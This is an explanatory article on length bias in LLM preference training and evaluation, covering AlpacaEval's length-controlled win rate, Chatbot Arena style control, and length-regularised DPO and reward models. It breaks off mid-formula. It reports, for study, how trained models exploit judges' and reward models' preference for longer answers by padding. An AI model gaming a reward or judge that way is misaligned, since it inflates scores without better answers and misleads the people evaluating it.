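# When an alignment method and its evaluation make the same correction

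## What is length bias, and why is it corrected in both training and evaluation?

Length bias is the tendency of a judge, or of a model that imitates one, to prefer longer answers by more than the extra content is worth. Developers train chat assistants on judgements of which answer is better, then measure them with more judgements of the same kind. If those judgements favour long answers, the models learn to write long answers and score well for it. Researchers therefore change the training data, the reward or the loss so that a model cannot gain just by writing more (a *training correction*). They also adjust evaluation scores to remove the effect of length (an *evaluation correction*). Many papers do both, and offer the corrected score as evidence that the corrected training worked.

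In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrected for length in both training and evaluation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preferences over three rounds, with a penalty on long answers from the second round on. They then scored it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The model's length-controlled win rate was 50.5%, meaning roughly that it would win half its comparisons if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The same training without the penalty reached 45.5%, so the penalty seems to have added five points.

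The order reverses on the uncorrected win rate, which is 57.6% without the penalty and 50.3% with it. The unpenalised model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, and the evaluation correction took 12 points off its score. The correction barely changed the penalised model's score, because its answers were already almost exactly as long as the baseline's. The five-point gain therefore depends on whether 12 points was the right amount to take off. If the right amount was about 7, the two models tied, and if it was less, the penalty made the model worse.

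There is other evidence for the penalty. The penalised model also did better on two other benchmarks with LLM judges, Arena-Hard (20.7 against 18.1) and MT-Bench (7.02 against 6.41), and Liu and colleagues describe meaningless repetition in the unpenalised model's answers. The penalty probably did help, but the length-controlled score, which is the number in the abstract, doesn't establish that by itself.

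### Preference pairs, reward models and win rates

Training on preferences starts with a prompt and two answers. A person, or another model, marks the better one, and the result is a preference pair. To get from many pairs to a number, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden reward $r$ and makes the probability of preferring answer A a logistic function of the reward difference:

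$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a language model that developers fit to the pairs using this formula, so that it can assign rewards to answers nobody has rated. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic method, an algorithm then adjusts the assistant to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The formula doesn't include why people preferred A, so if longer answers won more often in the data, the reward model will use length as a predictor.

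Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its derivation shows that the trained model already implies a reward for every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, equal to $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. The log term measures how much more probable the model makes the answer than the starting model did, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far training may drift from the starting model. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss, and minimising it raises the log term for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

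DPO also has the length problem. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) looked at a standard dialogue dataset in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (word pieces) and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5%. The DPO models amplified this slight preference for length, writing answers about twice as long as those in the data.

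Evaluation uses the same kind of comparison. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to decide which of two answers is better. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a baseline (GPT-4 Turbo), and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo assigns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself by construction.

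Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how far length alone could move this number. Asking the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own default responses to 22.9%, while asking the same model for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

Most of these papers take their human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because it was the largest public source of human votes, but internet users may also judge answers by surface features.

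### How strong the effect is

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the reward gain from preference training comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: web question answering (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack) and synthetic dialogue (RLCD). They then grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Improvement within bins made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

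They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on an answer's length and peaks at a target length $L$: $R = 1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by a simulated panel of LLMs.

| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 samples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
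| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues warn that their judges may prefer longer answers, which would be a simple explanation for the result, but the last column suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the untrained model gave longer answers than length-only training did (141 tokens against 118), and those answers won less than half the time. They guess that the penalty on drifting kept the model from padding with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive instead. If so, rewarding length alone also led the model to add some content.

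The effect was still present three years later, though less consistent. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, with winners only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. When they made every summary about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. They collected no human labels, so we can't tell how much of the 74% arose because the longer summary was better.

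By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). They limit the finding to their own set of judges and a single grading rubric. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Zarei and colleagues describe their length-equalised summaries as near-paraphrases of each other, and a judge choosing between near-paraphrases has little besides surface features to judge by.

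Recent studies have found reward models biased both for and against length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, report that standard Bradley-Terry reward models give longer replies higher scores across several datasets. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a sharper test by holding correctness fixed. For each of a set of school maths problems, they took a wrong answer, a concise right answer (171 words on average) and a wordy version of the right answer (477 words). They then checked whether reward models picked the right answer over the wrong one equally often when it was concise and when it was wordy. None of the five models they tested did. An older one favoured the wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long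 right one. Developers had trained those newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the curation overcorrected.

### Earned and unearned length

"Bias" may not be the right word for every preference for longer answers. Suppose someone asks why the moon is visible during the day. A model can lengthen its answer by explaining how the moon's phase determines when to look for it, or by restating a sentence it has already written. A judge who rewards the added explanation is doing the job properly.

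The extra content in longer answers justifies some of the preference for them. Length bias is only the preference that remains.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that much of the advantage of longer answers is earned. They split an answer's quality into "desirability" (correctness, consistency, absence of toxicity) and "information mass" (how much information it carries, measured as conditional entropy). When they repeated the text of GPT-4's answers so that each appeared three times, the answers became longer without gaining information, and they lost to the originals. Detailed answers, which carried more information, beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. On this account, longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. However, the main judge in these experiments was GPT-4, so the results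 show GPT-4's preferences, which may differ from a reader's.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tried to measure separately how much five judges favour length itself and how much they favour the content a longer answer can add. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. Each judge's score was how often it chose the longer answer minus how often it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to zero and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other was cut off partway. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The samples are small, but they show that a judge that favours complete answers can also have a large preference for padding (Llama) or hardly any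 (GPT-4o).

Ordinary evaluation data mix both parts together in a single association between length and preference. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for reward models in general, comparing the average reward of responses with and without some attribute also picks up everything that tends to accompany the attribute. The aim is to measure the causal effect, which is how much the reward would change if only that attribute were different. *RATE* estimates this by having a language model rewrite a response to flip the attribute, then rewrite the result to flip it back. It compares the rewards of the two rewrites, so that side effects such as corrected typos cancel. Length poses a further difficulty that no estimator removes, because adding or cutting words usually changes the content of an answer, so it is hard to say what changing *only* its length would mean.

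A flat penalty per token applies equally to the sentence about the moon's phase and to the repetition. A regression that predicts the score at equal length has the same limitation if it accounts only for the number of extra words.

### Two directions of validation

Papers usually use the length-corrected metric as evidence that the method works. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), for instance, makes the length-controlled win rate its primary measure, on the grounds that automatic judges favour longer responses. *AdaDPO* (2026), which proposes another variant of DPO, relies more heavily on the correction. It treats the margin of the length-controlled win rate over the raw one as "the most direct evidence" that the method reduces length exploitation. AdaDPO's margin was larger than plain DPO's in 14 of 16 training configurations, while its raw win rate was higher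 in only 9. But if the judge favours length, shortening a model's answers will widen the margin whatever happens to their quality, so the margin is mostly evidence that the answers got shorter.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, are more careful. They acknowledge that extra tokens may be redundancy or useful detail, and they supplement a length-controlled score with a second judge and head-to-head comparisons with rival methods at matched lengths. But one of their comparisons follows the same pattern as the one in Liu and colleagues. On hard prompts, the model trained without length control led theirs by 0.6 points on the standard score and trailed it by 0.7 on the length-controlled score. They draw no conclusion from a difference that small, which seems right.

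A method's success also counts in favour of the metric, though this inference is less explicit. A length penalty is supposed to remove padding, so when it raises the length-controlled score, the score appears to respond to quality. Dubois and colleagues reasoned in a related way when they introduced length control. Open-source models that had gone through RLHF dropped the most in rank, which they took as consistent with the hypothesis that those models had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers. The new ranking would reassure anyone who already believed that. They also had evidence that didn't depend on this reasoning, since the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

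Without outside evidence of that sort, using each correction to justify the other is circular. The penalty and the metric both depend on an estimate of how much of the length effect does not reflect better quality. If that estimate is too high, the penalty removes useful content and the metric doesn't count the loss.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 published works on mitigating biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another bias or over-corrected. They also trained a small Llama model with their own length penalty. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

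## How does a regression take length out of an evaluation score?

AlpacaEval launched without a length correction. Its developers knew that length influenced the judge, but the human raters in their data had similar biases, so they randomised the order of the two answers and left length alone. Once the leaderboard became popular, it turned out that model builders could exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. The correction that Dubois and colleagues added in 2024 leaves the judge unchanged. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, estimates how much length contributed to them, and recomputes the win rate without that contribution.

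### From 805 verdicts to one score

Each model has 805 rows of data, one per instruction. A row holds the two answers' lengths and the judge's probability that the tested model's answer is better. The regression predicts that probability from three terms:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

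Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, $z_m$ and $z_b$ their answers, and $x$ the instruction. The three terms add up to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability, and log-odds of 0 mean an even chance.

The model term is a single number measuring how much better or worse the model is than the baseline overall. The instruction term accounts for the baseline doing better on some instructions than others (it might be much stronger on coding, for example). In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ terms set how closely the model's results follow that difficulty.

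The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of those differences, then passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1. The output is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three, so extra length adds very little once an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. The coefficient $\phi$ sets the weight of this output.

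Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the instruction difficulties once, using all the models on the leaderboard. Then they hold those difficulties fixed and fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model never changes an old score. This also gives each model its own length coefficient, which must be estimated from that model's own 805 comparisons.

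To get the length-controlled win rate, they drop the length term and average the predictions over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

For example, suppose a model has a model term of −0.2, a length coefficient of 0.8 and an instruction term of 0, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.762 = 0.609, so the sum is 0.409 and the predicted raw win rate is 60.1%. Removing the length term leaves a sum of −0.2 and a corrected win rate of 45.0%, so the model no longer beats the baseline. If the answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the predicted raw rate would be 30.8%, and the corrected rate would still be 45.0%.

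Under the formula, as with an ordinary win rate, a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model with the baseline turns a score of 45% into 55%. Both properties hold because every term changes sign when the two are swapped.

### A controlled direct effect

Dubois and colleagues take the framework for this what-if score from causal inference. Changing the model can change the verdict directly, through what the answers contain, or indirectly, by making the answers longer. This makes length a *mediator*, a variable on the path from cause to effect. The *controlled direct effect* is the effect that remains when you hold the mediator at a chosen value, in this case the baseline's length.

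A regression recovers the effect of length on the verdict only if nothing outside the regression influences both. That is a strong assumption for language models. Suppose a model writes more on subjects it knows well. Its longer answers will win more often because they are better informed. The regression has no measure of how well informed an answer is, so the length coefficient includes this advantage, and dropping the length term removes it from the score.

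If a model is better because it gives fuller answers, that benefit comes through length, so a controlled direct effect excludes it by definition. Even a perfect estimate would therefore leave out something a user might care about. Dubois and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that the score assumes you want to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

The correction moves scores a lot. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

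### Tests of the correction

Dubois and colleagues checked the corrected score in three ways, first by comparing it with Chatbot Arena. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards, but the bootstrap p-value for this increase is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The models also range from weak early ones to GPT-4 Turbo, and a metric can put such a wide range in nearly the right order without reliably measuring a five-point gap between two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

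They then tested how much a prompt alone could change a score, which they call *length gameability*. They asked six models to be concise, to answer normally, or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's raw win rate varied by more than 41 points across the three prompts, while its corrected rate varied by less than 10, from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across all six models, the correction reduced the spread of the three scores relative to their size from about 25% to 10%.

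That relative measure somewhat overstates the improvement for models with short answers. The June 2023 GPT-4 moved 13.8 points between the concise and detailed prompts on the raw score (9.4% to 23.2%) and 12.2 points on the corrected score (21.6% to 33.8%). Part of the relative improvement comes from the corrected scores being higher. On the log-odds scale the gap shrinks from 1.07 to 0.62, so the correction removes some of the sensitivity, but much less than all of it. It isn't obvious that the correction should remove all of it, because a model told to be brief will sometimes leave out something useful, and a good metric should reflect that.

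The third test was a deliberate attack. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%. But the model now won whenever its answers were of normal length and lost whenever they were short, so the regression naturally attributed the losses to length. Without safeguards, the corrected win rate was 25.9%.

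Their defence was regularisation, a penalty on large values of the length coefficient. With the penalty, the fit attributes a poor record to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the attacked score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and they report no noticeable effect on models that weren't cheating.

They also compared the regression with two simpler corrections that people in the field had proposed. A *length-balanced* win rate gives equal weight to the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's and the win rate on shorter ones. A *length-normalised* win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length.

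| | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Length-normalised | Length-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Spread across the three prompts | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by the truncation attack | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

The length-balanced score does badly under attack because it needs enough answers both longer and shorter than the baseline's. After truncation, few answers are longer, and nearly all of those are good, yet they count for half the score. The length-normalised score withstands truncation better than the regression does and performs nearly as well in other respects. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it estimates a defined causal quantity and can still be read as a win rate, unlike most normalised scores.

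### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has human voters instead of an LLM judge, but they like long answers too. In August 2024 the research group that then ran the site announced a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Arena ratings come from a Bradley-Terry regression in which each model has a strength $\beta$. Style control adds measured differences in style, $Z$, with coefficients $\gamma$:

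$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top Z\big)$$

The style features in the Arena regression are token length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists written in markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting. For each feature, LMSYS take the relative difference between the two answers, $(\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B)/(\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B)$, and then normalise it. They use relative differences because a gap of 20 tokens matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The published rating is the model's $\beta$, its strength after accounting for the style differences. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, the Arena's has one length coefficient for all models, estimated from every vote on the site.

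Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the markdown features. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer would have a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match. In the adjusted rankings, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

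LMSYS also ran the regression with the markdown features alone. The coefficient for lists was 0.111, but it dropped to 0.031 when they included length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the first regression attributed to lists some of the effect that the fuller one attributes to length. Some of the effect attributed to length could likewise come from a factor missing from the regression. LMSYS warn that their analysis is observational and that a hidden factor, such as step-by-step reasoning, might make an answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials to test for such factors.

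In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added two features to the list: the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a Gemini model sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. The length coefficient hardly moved (0.238), and none of the new coefficients exceeded 0.05 in size. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think the second result comes from users who ask the chatbot to roast them. If they are right, these users asked for a very negative tone, and it would be odd to call their preference for it a bias.

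Scale AI, a data-labelling company, built a similar leaderboard from votes on its own chat platform. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The leaderboard's regression uses the plain difference in tokens, a count of markdown elements, and the difference in loading time.

### Both tools at the end of 2026

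Style control is now routine on the site, which has become a company called Arena. Since April 2026 Arena has offered the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, and the text, vision, search and document rankings each come with and without style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. That makes the correction predictable, but a stable length coefficient could equally reflect a stable preference for the content that comes with length.

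Arena doesn't apply this correction everywhere. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary regression by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in chat. In May 2026 Arena added two more features to the regression for votes that interrupt an ordinary conversation. One accounts for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. This method suits position much better than length, since appearing on the left can't make an answer more useful.

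Length-controlled AlpacaEval is still a standard measure in papers on preference training. Its baseline answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo preview of November 2023, which papers also used as the judge. OpenAI removed that model from its API on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The stored baseline answers are still usable, but anyone without other access to the model needs a different judge for new answers.

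Papers from the second half of 2026 deal with this in different ways. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports raw and length-controlled win rates for twelve training methods, and its own method leads on both. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) takes most of its comparison scores from an earlier paper that used the old judge. Its method is ahead of DPO on the length-controlled rate (49.0% against 48.2%) but behind on the raw rate (44.8% against 47.5%), so which method looks better depends on whether the scores are corrected for length.

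*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports a length-controlled rate against a much older baseline, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and lists GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 as its independent evaluators. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) keeps the 805 instructions but drops the regression. It compares each trained model with its own untrained version, tells the judge (GPT-4.1 mini) not to prefer an answer just because it is longer, and reports the raw win rate. Scores from these papers are not comparable with each other or with the 2024 leaderboard, even though they share a name or a set of instructions.

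Researchers also trust the correction a good deal. *AdaDPO* found that its method and plain DPO were statistically tied on Arena-Hard and gave answers of similar length. Because Arena-Hard has no length-controlled score, the paper cautions that it can't fully separate length from quality there. This implies that a length-controlled score would separate them, but whether it does depends on four assumptions.

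### What the regression assumes

One assumption, made by both tools, is that the effects of length and quality add on the log-odds scale without interacting. For a given model, an extra paragraph then has the same effect on the log-odds whether the user asked for a capital city or a travel itinerary. The effect in percentage points still depends on the starting win rate. Removing 0.609 from the log-odds takes a 60.1% win rate down to 45.0%, but takes 95% down only to 91.2%. AlpacaEval lets the length coefficient vary by model but not by instruction, and Arena's experience with search suggests that the kind of task matters. If length raises the judge's preference on itineraries but not on capital cities, a single coefficient will be too small for itineraries and too large for capital cities. These errors would roughly cancel for a model that writes longer answers everywhere, but not for one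 that does so mainly on itineraries.

Someone also has to choose the curve that relates length to preference in the regression, and a different curve would give a different corrected score from the same verdicts. Consider two pairs of answers, one of 100 and 200 tokens and the other of 1,000 and 1,100. With Scale AI's plain difference, the two gaps are the same size. With Arena's relative difference, before normalising, the first is seven times as large as the second (0.333 against 0.048). In AlpacaEval, the two gaps count equally within one model, but how much they count depends on how much that model's lengths vary. A gap of 300 tokens could be one standard deviation for one model and three for another whose lengths vary less. There are sensible arguments for each choice. Dubois and colleagues, for example, used tanh because they expected strongly diminishing returns to length.

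A more consequential assumption is that length has no value in itself. Setting the length term to zero treats the whole coefficient as bias, including any part that reflects useful content. Scale AI's loading-time feature shows how this can go wrong. Voters on its platform preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the regression could explain the preference. Models that reason at length before answering are slow, and Scale AI also found that this extra reasoning helped on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th. If the extra time led to better answers, the control subtracted part of what the leaderboard was supposed to measure. The problem is greater for length, since extra content nearly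 always takes extra words.

The last assumption is that the fitted curve still holds at equal length, even if the model never wrote answers the same length as the baseline's. This is harmless for many models because their answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter, so equal length falls within the data. But if a model's answers are always between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations shorter than the baseline's, tanh runs only from −0.905 to −0.987. The length feature is then nearly constant, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from that of the model term, which is exactly constant.

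The following two fits show how much can still vary. In both, the model wins about 30% of its comparisons and the instruction term is zero.

| | Weak length effect | Strong length effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.66 | 0.11 |
| Length coefficient | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Predicted win rate, 1.5 standard deviations shorter | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Predicted win rate, 2.5 standard deviations shorter | 29.8% | 29.4% |
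| Length-controlled win rate | 34.1% | 52.7% |

Wherever the model has produced answers, the two fits agree to within about one percentage point. With 805 comparisons, the standard error of a 30% win rate is about 1.6 points if each verdict is a plain win or loss, so we can't tell from the data which fit is right. At equal length they differ by nearly 19 points, with the model clearly worse than the baseline under one fit and slightly better under the other. The regularisation decides between them by favouring the smaller length coefficient. Dubois and colleagues chose it to stop cheating, not because they had evidence about how terse models would do if they wrote more.

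This extreme example is derived from the shape of the curve, not from measurements of real models. Milder versions should arise whenever nearly all of a model's responses are longer than the baseline's, or nearly all are shorter. Arena's shared coefficient gives some protection because votes on other models help determine it, but only if length affects votes for a terse model as much as it does for other models.

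The problem also makes some comparisons uneven. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the penalised model's corrected score stays close to the judge's actual verdicts, but the unpenalised model is much wordier, so its corrected score is mostly a prediction about answers it didn't write.

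## How do training methods take length out of the reward?

AlpacaEval's regression corrects verdicts that a judge has already given. A training correction has to act earlier, on the reward that the model learns to raise, so it needs its own estimate of how much of that reward comes from length. The simplest of the main methods assume that every extra token adds the same amount to the reward, while others estimate a curve from the rewards themselves.

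### A fixed price per token

A linear length penalty replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ with

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ is the price of each token. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to an answer of 300 tokens and 1.4 to an answer of 150. At a price of 0.005 per token the scores become 0.5 and 0.65, so the shorter answer now wins. Training then continues as usual on the new scores.

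If the effect of length on the reward is linear, the right penalty per unit of length is the slope of that line. Lamparth and colleagues describe many corrections as versions of one operation, which regresses the reward on length and other surface features and then subtracts the fitted length term. In the data used for the fit, the remaining reward has no linear dependence on length. But the slope, like AlpacaEval's length coefficient, also includes the effects of other qualities that tend to accompany length. It also applies only to the data used for the fit, and a model in training soon writes answers unlike those.

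Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran into the second problem when they tried a linear penalty as a baseline in *ODIN*. To remove the correlation, they would have needed the covariance between reward and length, which can keep changing during reinforcement learning as the answers change, so they used a constant $\alpha$ instead and tuned it by hand. Lamparth and colleagues also used constants, subtracting 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, in the experiment that left their small Llama model overconfident.

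The effect of a constant length penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between reward models. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the same penalty, 0.001 per character, to a range of reward models. It helped most of them but did not help at least one, which they attributed to the difference in scale.

### The same price inside DPO

Since DPO has no separate reward model to penalise, Park and colleagues add the penalty to the objective that DPO starts from:

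$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term, with weight $\beta$, is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Since $r - \alpha|y|$ is just another reward function, the standard solution still applies. The best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of the penalised reward:

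$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference in reward between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Both answer the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss for length-regularised DPO, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function:

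$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\Big)\Big]$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. The term $\alpha|y_w|$ penalizes length despite its plus sign, because the loss falls as the expression inside $\sigma$ grows. If the preferred answer is longer, the length term has already made that expression larger, so making the answer more probable lowers the loss by less.

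The weight of each pair in an update is proportional to 1 minus the probability the formula currently gives the actual preference. At the start of training the two log terms are zero, so the weight depends only on length. With $\alpha = 0.01$, which Park and colleagues used for dialogue, a pair of equally long answers has a weight of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer, the length term is 2 and the weight falls to 0.12. If it is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times as much as when it is longer.

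The penalty's effect also depends on $\beta$. By the formula for $\pi^*$, one extra token multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$, relative to an answer with the same reward $r$. For $\alpha = 0.01$, that factor is 0.90 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.98 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

The derivation doesn't determine what $\alpha$ should be. Park and colleagues take $r$ to be whatever reward drives people's preferences, including any taste for length, justified or not. If those preferences were quality plus an unearned bonus of 0.01 per token, setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 would recover quality exactly. A lower value would leave some bias, and a higher one would penalise harmless length. Park and colleagues tried 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue and values up to 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts. The bias per token seems unlikely to differ that much between the two tasks, so $\alpha$ looks more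 like a control for answer length than an estimate of the bias.

They also found a case of the mismatch that Lamparth and colleagues describe. The reward implied by the DPO models had little or no correlation with length on answers in the training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained models wrote themselves. This range includes models trained with the penalty.

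In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) change DPO in a different way, without adding a length penalty. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. Their method, LD-DPO, counts the first 200 tokens of both answers in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of the other 100 by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a factor of 0 ignores the extra tokens. They recommend against setting the factor too low, because the extra tokens may contain things people really did prefer. Like a flat penalty, however, the factor doesn't distinguish useful content from repetition.

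### Zero correlation with length

*ODIN*'s own method builds the correction into the reward model. The model has two outputs, called heads, which read the same internal features. One is meant to score quality ($r^Q$) and the other length ($r^L$), and their sum has to predict which answer people preferred:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r^Q(y_w) + r^L(y_w) - r^Q(y_l) - r^L(y_l)\big)$$

Nothing in this formula makes one head about length and the other about quality, so a second loss does the sorting:

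$$\big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

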